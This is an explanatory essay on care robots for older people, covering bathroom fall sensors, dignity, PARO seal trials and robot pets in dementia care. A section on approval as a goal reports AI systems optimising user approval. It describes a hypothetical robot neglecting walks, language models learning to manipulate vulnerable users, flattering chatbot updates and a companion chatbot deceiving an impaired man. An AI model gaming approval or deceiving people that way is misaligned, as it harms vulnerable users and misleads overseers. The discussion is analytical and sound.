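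The rules of politeness also depend on the language. In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) write some of their robot's lines in English and translate them into Korean with software that can supply the honorific forms younger people use with their elders. A robot that used the wrong forms could insult its user.

### Detecting a fall in the bathroom

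A bathroom camera may save a man who has fallen, but it also routinely films him undressed. Other sensors reveal less, though each can miss some falls.

| Sensor | How it detects a fall | What it may miss or mistake | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | The body's posture and movement in the image | Falls behind a door or in the dark | Face, skin and everything he does |
| Depth sensor | The distance to each point, which gives the body's shape and height | Falls behind furniture; wet, shiny surfaces can confuse it | His outline and posture, but not his skin |
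| Radar | Reflected radio waves, which show distance and speed | A slow slide, or a second person moving nearby | Presence, movement and sometimes breathing |
| Floor sensor | The vibration of an impact | A soft fall, or a dropped shampoo bottle | Footsteps and the times of his visits |

Some systems combine sensors to make up for these weaknesses. *P2MFDS* (2025) uses radar to follow the body's movement and a vibration sensor to detect the impact, with data from real bathrooms. *Edge-Efficient Two-Stream Multimodal Architecture for Non-Intrusive Bathroom Fall Detection* (2026) tests a similar pair of sensors in a full-scale model of a wet bathroom. Both report better detection than earlier methods. Sidibé and Gersey (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Bathroom Monitoring for Elderly Emergencies Using PIR and LiDAR Sensors*, combine a cheap motion sensor with a laser that measures distance. Their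 system recognises when someone enters, sits down, leaves or lies motionless. It could therefore catch a slow slide to the floor that makes no thud, but they tested it in only five simulated episodes.

Accuracy figures for different sensors are hard to compare because researchers mostly test them on staged falls. A system by Yaniv Zigel and colleagues (2009) used floor vibration and sound to detect 97.5% of falls by a human-like doll, and correctly ignored 98.6% of other events. Erik Stone and Marjorie Skubic (2015) collected a total of nine years of data from depth sensors in 13 older people's apartments, but stunt actors performed 445 of the 454 falls. Glen Debard and colleagues (2012) filmed four older people at home for months and found their falls harder to detect than acted ones, partly because of walking aids and moved furniture. Accuracy can drop a lot on real falls. Fabio Bagalà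 and colleagues (2012) tested 13 methods for wearable sensors on 29 real falls, and the methods detected 57% of them on average.

False alarms also affect dignity. If a bathroom floor registers 20 harmless thuds a day, a system that ignores 98.6% of them will raise a false alarm about every three and a half days. Each one may bring a nurse through the door while a patient is on the toilet. The robot should first ask through the door whether the patient is all right, and call someone if the patient asks for help or doesn't answer.

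For most care home bathrooms, radar with a floor sensor seems a better choice than a camera. The system can send "possible fall, room 12" to the nurse on duty and delete the raw signal. The records it keeps still need limits, because a relative can learn a good deal about someone's bowels from a list of toilet visits. A resident who knows that her daughter reads the list may put off going to the toilet.

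### The Korean study of "ethical sensing"

Kim and colleagues faced the bathroom problem while designing Dori, a wheeled robot that looks like a teddy bear, for frail older people at home. They presented two dilemmas to 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff.

In the first dilemma, Mr A has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so that the robot can monitor him, but he doesn't want it to watch him undress. In the second, Mr K refuses his lunchtime medicine because it makes him very sleepy, and the robot hovers around him repeating the instruction. The table shows average answers about the first dilemma on a scale from 1 to 7.

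| Question | Care workers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Does observation harm dignity (1) or count as treatment (7)? | 6.05 | 4.88 |
| Does filming harm dignity (1) or not (7)? | 5.23 | 3.96 |
| If he asks the robot to stop filming, should it continue (1) or stop at once (7)? | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Does privacy (1) or fall detection (7) matter more? | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| Is telling the family about bowel movements and health a serious intrusion (1) or not (7)? | 5.82 | 4.72 |

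Care workers and medical staff both valued fall detection, but care workers were more willing to let the robot keep filming against Mr A's wishes. Kim and colleagues suggest that care workers see observation as part of their job. Yet care workers also tended to agree that older people or their families should be able to change the robot's privacy settings (4.86, against 5.08 among medical staff). Those settings are of little use to Mr A if the robot can keep filming him undressed after he objects.

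The evidence for a difference between the groups is modest. All the differences in the table except the one about filming are statistically significant at the 5% level, but none would remain so after a strict correction for the number of questions. Some questions also present a false choice, because observation can be treatment and still harm dignity.

The groups hardly differed on Mr K's medicine. Both opposed giving up at his first refusal, and many participants favoured at least three attempts. Dori therefore stops after three prompts and sends a record to his family and medical staff. None of the prompts deals with his reason for refusing, which his doctor would need to know.

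For Mr A, the researchers chose a technical compromise that lets Dori record a fall without storing a picture. Dori's software finds 33 points on the body in each camera image and uses 17 of them, including the shoulders, hips and knees, to work out his posture. If his hips bend abnormally, he has probably fallen. Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with a staged fall but give no detection rate.

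Showing Mr A as a stick figure protects his privacy if someone later looks through the files, but a camera is still pointing at him and he has to trust that it keeps no footage. If he tells Dori to turn it off, Dori explains why monitoring is necessary and asks him to confirm. It obeys a second "no", but during some care tasks it may ask up to three times, so he could end up arguing with it while undressed. In a bathroom, the camera should turn off at the first request and a less revealing sensor should replace it.

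No older people took part in the study. Kim and colleagues followed the care workers' judgements because Dori takes over part of the care workers' role, but Mr A is the person the camera would film in the bathroom. They also assumed that an older person's goals would match the family's, which leaves out the conflict Mr A would face if his son wanted the camera on.

### Whether a machine can respect dignity

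Some people would prefer a robot for intimate care because it can't think badly of them. Mihailov and Wangmo draw on interviews with 67 older people, relatives and professional carers in Switzerland about Pepper, a talking humanoid. One older woman would rather have a robot bathe her than the many different carers who now see her undressed. A relative said shame lasts into advanced dementia, especially for men washed by women. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, some interviewees thought a robot would make washing or changing nappies less stressful, and stressed that the patient should decide.

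Surveys suggest that people who already need help are more open to robots. *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels* (Lee, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 385 older people in Hong Kong, who rated tasks from 1 (only a human) to 5 (only a robot). For bathing, independent people averaged 1.86, partly dependent people 3.37 and dependent people 3.56. For dressing, the averages rose less across the same groups, from 2.51 to 2.98 and 3.13. For eating, all three groups leaned towards a human. This fits Felber and colleagues' view that robots suit tasks adults normally do alone, while people should still help with social ones such as meals.

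The Hong Kong researchers asked participants to imagine a robot that works as well as a human, and excluded people with diagnosed cognitive impairment. They also recruited in public places, so the 90 dependent participants were unusual among people who need help with at least four of six basic activities, because they were out in public.

*The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,273 Americans imagined living in a nursing home with either a human or a robot caregiver and rated their comfort from 0 to 6. For help with personal hygiene, the average was 3.93 with a human and 3.37 with a robot. For being given a drink, it was 4.84 and 4.06. The researchers had expected a wider gap for more intimate tasks, but the gap was smaller for hygiene than for being given a drink.

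Among the 114 participants who said they needed nursing care, comfort with a robot did not differ significantly from comfort with a human. In the simplest statistical model, comfort with hygiene was 0.63 points lower with a robot, but a 0.68-point increase for care-dependent participants cancelled this out. The increase fell to 0.46 points and was no longer significant once the model allowed reactions to robots to vary with age and sex. Neither survey shows why dependent people are more open to robots. They may feel less ashamed with a machine or be tired of waiting for staff.

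Critics object that a patient loses social recognition even if she feels no shame. In *Robots in aged care*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that robot care deprives older people of this recognition, and that the options open to them depend on designers' choices. A carer who washes an old man can show that she knows who he is, while a robot may use his name and remember that he likes the water hot without regarding him as a person.

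Felber and colleagues reply that a dog can't recognise human worth either, yet people find their relationships with dogs meaningful and dignified. The comparison is limited because people don't get dogs to replace nurses. Their better argument is that a robot confined to hygiene could leave staff more time to talk to residents. This would require managers not to cut staff, and it would not help a resident whose morning wash is the only time anybody talks to her.

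Many people share the critics' reaction. Some of the Swiss participants called Pepper cold and doubted that anyone could have a relationship with it. The relatives interviewed in *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* all opposed using robots for any care task, and most saw them as violating family values. But the relatives were speaking for their parents, who might not have shared their views, for example about being washed by a son.

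Almost all of this evidence concerns hypothetical robots, and Pepper cannot bathe people. Schönmann and colleagues cite one study of a real device, a robotic bathtub used with human help. The older people who tried it neither rejected it outright nor found it useful.

The case for using a robot also depends on nobody watching through it. Many humanoids still need a remote operator, so a woman who chose a robot to avoid being seen could be undressing while a stranger watches on a screen. Before it starts, the robot should tell her if a person can see her, and she should be able to refuse.

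Shame can also be reduced without a robot. Sharkey mentions a man with dementia who had 106 different carers in the last year of his life. For him, or for the Swiss woman who disliked so many people seeing her, having two regular carers might do as much for dignity as a robot would.

### Emergencies and everyday exposure

In an emergency on an acute ward, staff may have to cut off a patient's clothes without asking. A robot that insisted on her consent or held a towel in the way would be dangerous. It can draw the curtain, keep clear and leave its camera off unless the team needs the images. Once the emergency is over, it no longer justifies leaving her exposed. Sharkey quotes a report of a woman left naked and covered in urine, in full view, in a hospital side room. Her treatment didn't require this, and a robot that notices a patient in that state should call someone to wash and cover her.

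In a care home, a resident may be exposed only briefly during each wash, but it happens every day. Being uncovered for five minutes longer than necessary each morning adds up to about 30 hours a year. She will also meet the staff who wash her at other times, such as lunch. Because she lives there, staff can find out whether she prefers help from a woman, a particular carer or a robot, and ask again later because she may change her mind.

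Opinions differ on whether robots belong in care homes or private homes. In *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, carers and some older people living at home thought robots were more appropriate in a nursing home. One advantage of a nursing home is that someone is nearby to take over when a patient refuses the robot's help. At home, a robot that stops halfway through a wash may leave the patient waiting in a towel until the next visit, so it shouldn't begin unless someone can get there soon.

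## Satisfaction and psychological wellbeing

A resident may be annoyed by a robot's care even when it washes her gently and keeps her covered. Satisfaction, the patient's own judgement of the care, often goes together with wellbeing, but a woman recovering from a stroke may be more satisfied with a robot that lets her stay in her chair than with one that gets her walking, even if walking is better for her wellbeing.

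### Measuring satisfaction and wellbeing

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) groups the results of robot trials under seven outcomes, none of which is satisfaction. Most trials with dementia patients record mood and behaviour, but they rarely measure them the same way. The studies covered by *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* used more than a dozen scales, and the table shows the main kinds.

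| Measure | Who supplies the answer | Problem in advanced dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | The patient | She may not follow the questions or remember the care |
| Geriatric Depression Scale | The patient, by answering yes or no | It relies on her memory of the past week |
| Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia | A clinician who talks to a carer and sees the patient | It still works, but illness can also cause weight loss or poor sleep |
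| Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory | Staff, from memory | It counts behaviour whatever the cause |
| Filmed engagement and emotion | Observers who code the video | It still works, but attention is not the same as benefit |
| Quality of life by proxy | A relative or carer | It partly reflects how the proxy feels |

A robot that lowers agitation scores has not necessarily made anyone feel better, because staff rate behaviour. The short form of the agitation inventory lists 14 behaviours, and staff rate how often each occurred in the past two weeks from 1 to 5. A woman who shouts because she needs the toilet scores higher than one slumped in her chair after a sedative.

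Staff ratings can also differ from observers' findings in the same trial. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* describes a pilot of the robotic seal PARO with 43 residents who had dementia and chronic pain. Observed signs of pain improved and residents took less as-needed medication, but staff ratings of pain, agitation, anxiety and depression showed no significant difference.

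Some people with dementia can say what they think of a robot if the question is simple and the robot is in front of them. Koh, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*, took a robot pet to interviews with five residents, aged 86 to 99, of an Australian care home. They asked the residents what the pet did for them and what they disliked. One woman explained that reaching out to pat it hurt her shoulder, so an observer coding a film might have recorded her as uninterested.

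### How PARO responds

PARO looks like a baby harp seal and weighs 2.7 kg. According to *Social robots in advanced dementia*, it has sensors for posture, touch, sound and light. It can open and close its eyes and move its neck, front flippers and tail, but it can't crawl. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* adds that its software contains a basic model of emotions, with states such as happiness, anger and sleepiness, and that it can learn to respond to a name.

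When a resident strokes PARO's back, the touch sensors register her hand, the software shifts towards a "happy" state, and the robot seal lifts its head and coos. *Living With Seal Robots* (2007), by Kazuyoshi Wada and PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, explains that PARO also learns in a limited way. The software gives stroking a positive value and hitting a negative one, and PARO gradually repeats whatever it was doing when someone stroked it. If the resident strokes it just after it turns towards her voice, it will turn that way more often. PARO has no information about why she is stroking it, so it coos the same way whether she is amused or crying.

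### The seal, the same seal switched off, and usual care

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the most informative trial of PARO. The trial randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups. In nine homes, residents got PARO for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, they got a plush toy, a PARO with its robotic features disabled. The other nine homes continued usual care. An assistant handed over the seal with a fixed introduction and left, so that a therapist's skill could not explain the results. Most residents were severely impaired, with average scores of 6.5 to 8.3 out of 30 on a test of memory and thinking.

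Observers coded films of each resident before and during a session. Each behaviour's score is based on how long it lasted, and the table gives the differences in points after ten weeks.

| Outcome | PARO compared with the toy | PARO compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.1 more | Not applicable |
| Talking in connection with the seal | 3.6 more | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | 1.1 more |
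| Improvement in filmed agitation | No significant difference | 3.3 more |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The effect on looking was medium, and the others were small. The trial doesn't show that the electronics calm people. PARO reduced agitation more than usual care and the toy did not, but the direct comparison between PARO and the toy showed no significant difference. Much of the calming may come from having something soft and as heavy as a newborn baby, or from a visit by the person who brings it. The sensors and motors clearly did make people pay more attention. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes an earlier comparison in which 30 residents likewise talked more to PARO than to a stuffed lion, but both groups interacted more with staff.

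The staff ratings are weak evidence either way. Many staff left the form unfinished, and changes in the score are available for only 209 of the 415 residents. The researchers filled the gaps with earlier ratings, which can hide an improvement. The films have a weakness too, because observers could see what was in the resident's lap.

The pleasure PARO gave also faded. Its advantage over usual care fell from 6.6 points in the first week to 4.1 in the fifth and 2.2 in the tenth, and no benefit remained five weeks after the sessions ended. *Effect of a Group-Based Personal Assistive RObot (PARO) Robot Intervention on Cognitive* (2024) reports a similar pattern in people with mild dementia, whose physiological measures improved by week six but had worsened again by week ten.

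Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may work well where money is short. Koh and colleagues put the price of a PARO robotic seal at about 8,000 Australian dollars, compared with 250 to 300 for the simpler Joy for All cats and dogs, which purr, bark and move when touched.

### What the reviews add

Kim and Jeon covered 34 randomised trials with 2,476 people, including children and older adults. They report each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between groups divided by how much individuals vary. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, and positive values favour the robot. The confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average effect. A ward manager needs the prediction interval, which shows the range in which the effect would probably fall in a new place.

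| Outcome | Trials | Average effect (g) | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety or delusions | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 |
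| Social and communication skills | 5 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 | −1.66 to 2.56 |
| Thinking and memory | 4 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |

Only the first result is statistically significant, and it lost significance in five of the six analyses that each left out one trial. Every prediction interval includes zero. Kim and Jeon rate the certainty as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for everything else, and conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use.

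In their review, three trials contribute the same agitation or anxiety scale to both of the first two rows, so these findings are not independent. The text also repeats the Australian trial's agitation result under another trial's name. That may be only a writing error, but it is a reason to check the original trials before quoting the details.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sound much more hopeful in *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia*. Of the 16 studies they reviewed, 15 reported better social interaction, but nine of the 16 had no control group and some relied on interviews. The remaining study was a trial of Joy for All pets in British care homes. Wang and colleagues describe a marginal improvement in its communication scores, but higher scores on that scale mean more difficulty. Communication worsened slightly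 in both groups. It worsened less in the group with pets, but the difference was not significant. The same trial produced the largest effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms in Kim and Jeon's review, so a pet may ease distress without helping people communicate.

Other reviews are inconclusive. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions for improving* quality of life in dementia found a significant gain in two of seven robot studies and a significant decline in one group that used PARO. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* found that 16 earlier systematic reviews consistently compared robots with usual care, a comparison that can't show whether a robot does more than a toy.

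It is also unclear who benefits most from PARO. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia* cites a study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from it. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, however, cites a review suggesting that it helps more in advanced dementia. Staff have to find out resident by resident. One therapist in *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility* thought over half the residents were really interested, while others called the seals "a load of rubbish".

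Sometimes the measured benefit is to carers. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared weekly sessions with sessions three times a week in six Japanese group homes. The burden on carers fell significantly more with three sessions a week, but residents' symptoms did not fall significantly more. Relief for carers is valuable and may make them more patient with residents, but a home should not report it as an improvement in residents' wellbeing.

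### Robot pets in hospital

*IT'S MY BUDDY* (Hung and Chaudhury, 2019) describes how ten older patients with dementia responded to PARO, a robotic seal, on the geriatric unit of a large Canadian hospital. The researchers filmed and talked to the patients while they used the robot, interviewed ten staff, and held two focus groups. Both this paper and a fuller account, *Exploring the perceptions of people with dementia about the social robot PARO* (Hung, Gregorio and colleagues, 2019), rely mainly on the patients' own words. Patients called the seal a buddy, which the researchers took to mean that it helped them keep a sense of who they were. It also gave people on the ward something to talk about and made the place feel less clinical. The study shows what PARO can mean to a patient, but with ten patients and no comparison group, it can't show how many would respond this way or whether they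 recovered any better.

Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, compared the robot with human company. They gave 45 patients with dementia or delirium two one-hour visits from PARO and 42 others two visits from a research assistant. Agitation scores started at about 9 in both groups. Twenty minutes into the first visit they were 3.9 with PARO and 7.0 with the assistant, but the gap was no longer significant later in the hour. Pain scores were also lower with PARO on the first day. On the second day there was no difference. The effect was brief, and an unfamiliar research assistant is an easier comparison for the robot than a relative, but 20 calmer minutes may be enough to change a dressing.

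A trial at Sarasota Memorial Hospital in Florida has attracted more attention than its published evidence justifies. The hospital enrolled roughly 100 patients aged 65 or over with mild to moderate dementia and gave half of them, chosen at random, a Joy for All robotic cat or dog to keep. In February 2026, Sarasota Memorial's *Innovative Trial Using Robotic Pets Enhances Dementia Care, Patient Outcomes at SMH* (2026) reported that patients with pets had fewer drops in blood pressure and heart rate, fewer episodes that can lead to falls, and shorter stays, and were more likely to go home rather than to a care facility. The statement contains no figures. The Dutch trade outlet ICT&health pointed out that the findings were unpublished. In June, the hospital's own copywriter wrote in *Robotic Pets Yield “Paw-sitive” Results in Dementia Care* (Lederer, 2026) that the team still planned to share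 the final results.

The trial's registration makes the announcement harder to interpret. Sarasota Memorial's *Assessing the effects of robotic pets on patients with dementia* lists delirium scores first among the planned measures, along with length of stay, sedating drugs given by drip, restraint, falls and dislodged drips. The February statement reports nothing about delirium, drugs or restraint. With so many measures, one or two can easily favour the pets by chance. Whether a patient goes home also depends on who is there to look after her, and in a group of about 50, a few patients with devoted spouses could shift the result. The claims may be true, but a hospital shouldn't buy robotic pets to shorten stays until it has seen the numbers.

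### When approval becomes the goal

PARO's habit of repeating what earned a stroke is harmless because it has no unpleasant duties. A robot that also reminds people to wash, exercise or take medicine could learn to avoid those tasks. Suppose its software keeps an estimate Q of how well each action goes down and updates it after every reaction r, scored from 0 to 1:

Qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ + 0.1 × (r − Qₙ)

A robot estimates how a resident will react to two activities, starting at 0.5 for each. She always reacts to her favourite song with 0.8 and to a suggested walk with 0.3. After ten tries of each, the estimates are about 0.70 and 0.37, so a robot that picks the higher one plays the song. Walking would strengthen her legs by next month, but the reward r doesn't include that benefit. Without being told to, the robot neglects her leg strength while her satisfaction score goes up.

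Engagement is an equally poor goal. One Norwegian study that Wang and colleagues include filmed 23 residents in group sessions with PARO. Between the second week and the tenth, the share of time they spent talking to the seal on their lap fell from 9.0% to 6.7%, while smiling and laughing towards each other rose from 0.8% to 1.5%. Most people would call that progress, but a robot trained to hold attention would have tried to draw the residents' attention back to itself.

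There seems to be no published case of a care robot learning to skip needed care, so the risk is still theoretical for these machines. The evidence comes from language models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. It later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened a safeguard against flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) describes language models trained on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. If the same happened in a care home, average satisfaction scores would look fine even though the residents least able to complain were being harmed.

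Real people also reward flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that participants trusted and preferred chatbots that took their side in a quarrel, although the flattery made them less willing to reconcile. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that when users said goodbye to companion apps, more than a third of the replies used guilt or similar pressure to keep them talking. These studies involved adults in general, not people with dementia, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would affect patients.

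### Talking companions and older users

Recent studies of older users have found clumsy robots more often than manipulative ones. Bahar Irfan and colleagues (2025) had 34 older Swedish speakers talk to a robot head that ran on GPT-3.5. The robot interrupted them, answered slowly, repeated itself and made things up, which left some users frustrated, confused or worried. Current models are several generations newer and talk far more fluently, which removes the irritation but also makes false statements easier to believe.

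Several studies in Wang and colleagues' review suggest that a talking robot can encourage people to talk to each other. When researchers placed a small robot, Sota, in a Japanese nursing home for four days, the average number of conversations that two women, aged 104 and 87, had with other residents rose from 1.5 to 10.3. At an Israeli day centre, people became more active in a group that talked freely with another small robot, RoBoHoN. The nursing home result is weak evidence because it covers only two women over four days, and the robot's novelty may have given people something to talk about. Still, the number of conversations with other residents is a better measure than the number with the robot.

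The worst known case involved a chatbot rather than a care robot. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a flirtatious Meta chatbot had assured Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke, that it was a real woman and had given him an address. He died after falling on his way to meet it. The report doesn't establish that training for engagement produced the invitation, but it shows what can happen when a persuasive companion talks to someone who can't tell what it is.

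The robot should still respond to a patient's displeasure, because in advanced dementia it may be her only way of refusing. It should use her reactions to decide how to offer a walk, such as which voice to use and whether to suggest it before or after tea, but not whether to stop offering it. If she keeps reacting badly, the robot should tell a nurse, who can find out whether her shoes pinch or she no longer wants to go for walks. Staff can check whether the robot is avoiding care that patients dislike by counting how often it offers each kind and looking for any that became less frequent while satisfaction rose.

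### Patients who think the pet is alive

At a veterans' hospital in California, a patient named Bryce Lee strokes PARO, a robotic seal. According to the radio station KALW, he may not know that it is a robot. He seldom speaks, but his recreation therapist gets him talking by asking what the seal eats and whether it catches its own fish.

In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Robert Sparrow argued that people benefit much from a robot pet only if they deceive themselves about what it is. He believes we have a duty to see the world accurately, that this self-deception is a sentimental failure to do so, and that it is unethical to build machines that encourage it. Russell Blackford replied in *Robots and reality* (2012) that truthfulness is a virtue with exceptions, and that people indulge in mild sentimentality every day without losing their grip on reality.

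Neither argument quite fits Mr Lee, because he can't have a duty he can no longer fulfil, and Blackford's defence suits people who half know they are pretending. The moral question concerns whoever puts the seal in his lap. Two papers by Amanda and Noel Sharkey are more useful here. *Granny and the robots* (2012) lists deception among the dangers of robot care but accepts that robots could improve older people's lives. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021) argues that a robot can deceive even if nobody intends it to, and that the wrong depends on the resulting harm, for example when people trust a machine too much or neglect each other in favour of it.

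By that standard, a belief that the seal cares may matter more than a belief that it is alive. *Seal makes splash with seniors*, in I Advance Senior Care, quotes a resident of a Japanese nursing home who feels light and happy when the seal "understands my feelings". An employee there says it has the same effect as a family visit. If relatives or managers came to agree with the employee, the resident could lose visits from people who do understand her feelings.

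John Danaher's strongest criticism in *Robot Betrayal* (2020) is of robots that hide an ability. A robot seal that secretly recorded conversations for the ward would wrong even a patient who knew it was a machine.

Believing that a robot cat is alive can also be a burden. Koh and colleagues cite research in which people with dementia wanted to feed and stroke a robot cat, and caring for it gave them a sense of purpose. The same people might lie awake because the cat hasn't eaten, or think it has died when the battery runs out. Staff can reduce this risk by introducing the cat as a robot every time and answering truthfully if asked. As with the stories some homes use to turn people back from the door, staff should avoid saying anything false. The therapist's question about fish invites Mr Lee to imagine something without asserting that it is true. If someone has been told the cat is a robot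 and still calls it alive, correcting them again at every visit would not help anyone.

### Attachment and withdrawal

People who enjoy a companion robot or toy may suffer when it is taken away. Moyle and colleagues recorded more anger in the PARO group than in the usual-care group in the first and fifth weeks. The films showed that a few residents accounted for much of the anger, and that they were not angry with the seal. Some objected when the session interrupted what they were doing, when other residents kept handling the seal, or when the assistant took it away. Five weeks after the last session, residents who had had the plush toy showed less pleasure than those who had never had one. This is one result among many and may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that ending a trial does no harm.

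Attachment can also bring large gains. In Koh and colleagues' study, a woman who had kept to her room for years began spending time in the common areas after she became attached to a robot dog. "She never thought about this place as a home, till the dog came along," her daughter said. If a care home lent her the dog for a six-week study and then took it back, she might go back to staying in her room.

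Hospitals can avoid this by letting patients keep the robot pet, as Sarasota did and as UCHealth does for patients with moderate to advanced dementia on one of its units. This is possible with a cheap robot cat, but a ward would have to take back an 8,000-dollar robot seal. Robots that depend on a company's servers can fail if the company closes. When the American firm Embodied ran out of money in December 2024, it told families that Moxie, its talking robot for children, would soon stop working, and parents had to explain this to children who regarded it as a friend. A care home should ask what a robot will still do if its maker closes. It also needs a spare for when the robot is being repaired, and a plan for ending sessions gradually, with a person spending that time with the resident instead.

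### A frightened patient, a long stay and a needle

A frightened hospital patient may need comfort only until a scan is over or a relative arrives, so a robotic pet's novelty can help even if the effect soon wears off. A charge nurse at UCHealth says the pets have already reduced the need for staff to sit with agitated patients, although nobody has published a comparison. However, staff may mistake calm for recovery. Some patients with delirium become quiet and drowsy, and a patient lying still with a purring robotic cat may have an infection that nobody is looking for. Nurses should keep checking for pain and delirium as often as before, and the number of sedatives a patient needs is a better measure than how much she likes the cat.

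A companion robot in a care home has to be worth having after several months. Koh and colleagues had staff bring two kinds of robotic pet to each session so that residents could choose, and nobody chose the bird. One woman who usually preferred dogs liked the cat, so anyone choosing for her from her history alone would have been misled. The home already owned a robotic seal, but a staff member said it had ended up in a cupboard because residents couldn't relate to it. Another resident, who walked about restlessly, sat down with the pet and fell asleep two or three times. This may have been welcome rest or a missed chance to find out what she was looking for. Staff were free to leave residents alone with the pets but stayed for every session, so some of the benefit probably came from the staff. Moyle and colleagues advise using PARO when staff are busy with something else, but never as a replacement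 for their time. Good measures for a care home include how often a resident leaves her room, whom she talks to, and whether she still reaches for the pet in the third month.

Children about to have a needle can usually say how frightened they are or point to a face on a chart, so nobody else has to judge the robot for them. In one trial that Kim and Jeon reviewed, by Samina Ali and colleagues (2021), a humanoid robot distracted children while staff inserted a drip. The children showed less distress (g = 0.37), but their pain did not fall significantly. In another trial, with the humanoid Nao, the stress hormone cortisol fell so much (g = 2.36) that the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. In a laboratory study, however, healthy children who had just been through something stressful lost more of their good mood with a robot than without one.

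The robot meets a child who is about to get a needle once, for a few minutes, so it hardly matters whether its novelty fades or she would grow attached to it over time. Pleasing her is still the wrong goal, because she would be most pleased to leave without the needle. The robot can let her choose which arm or which song, and help her breathe slowly. If it promises that the needle won't hurt and it does, she has reason to distrust both the robot and the nurse before the next one.
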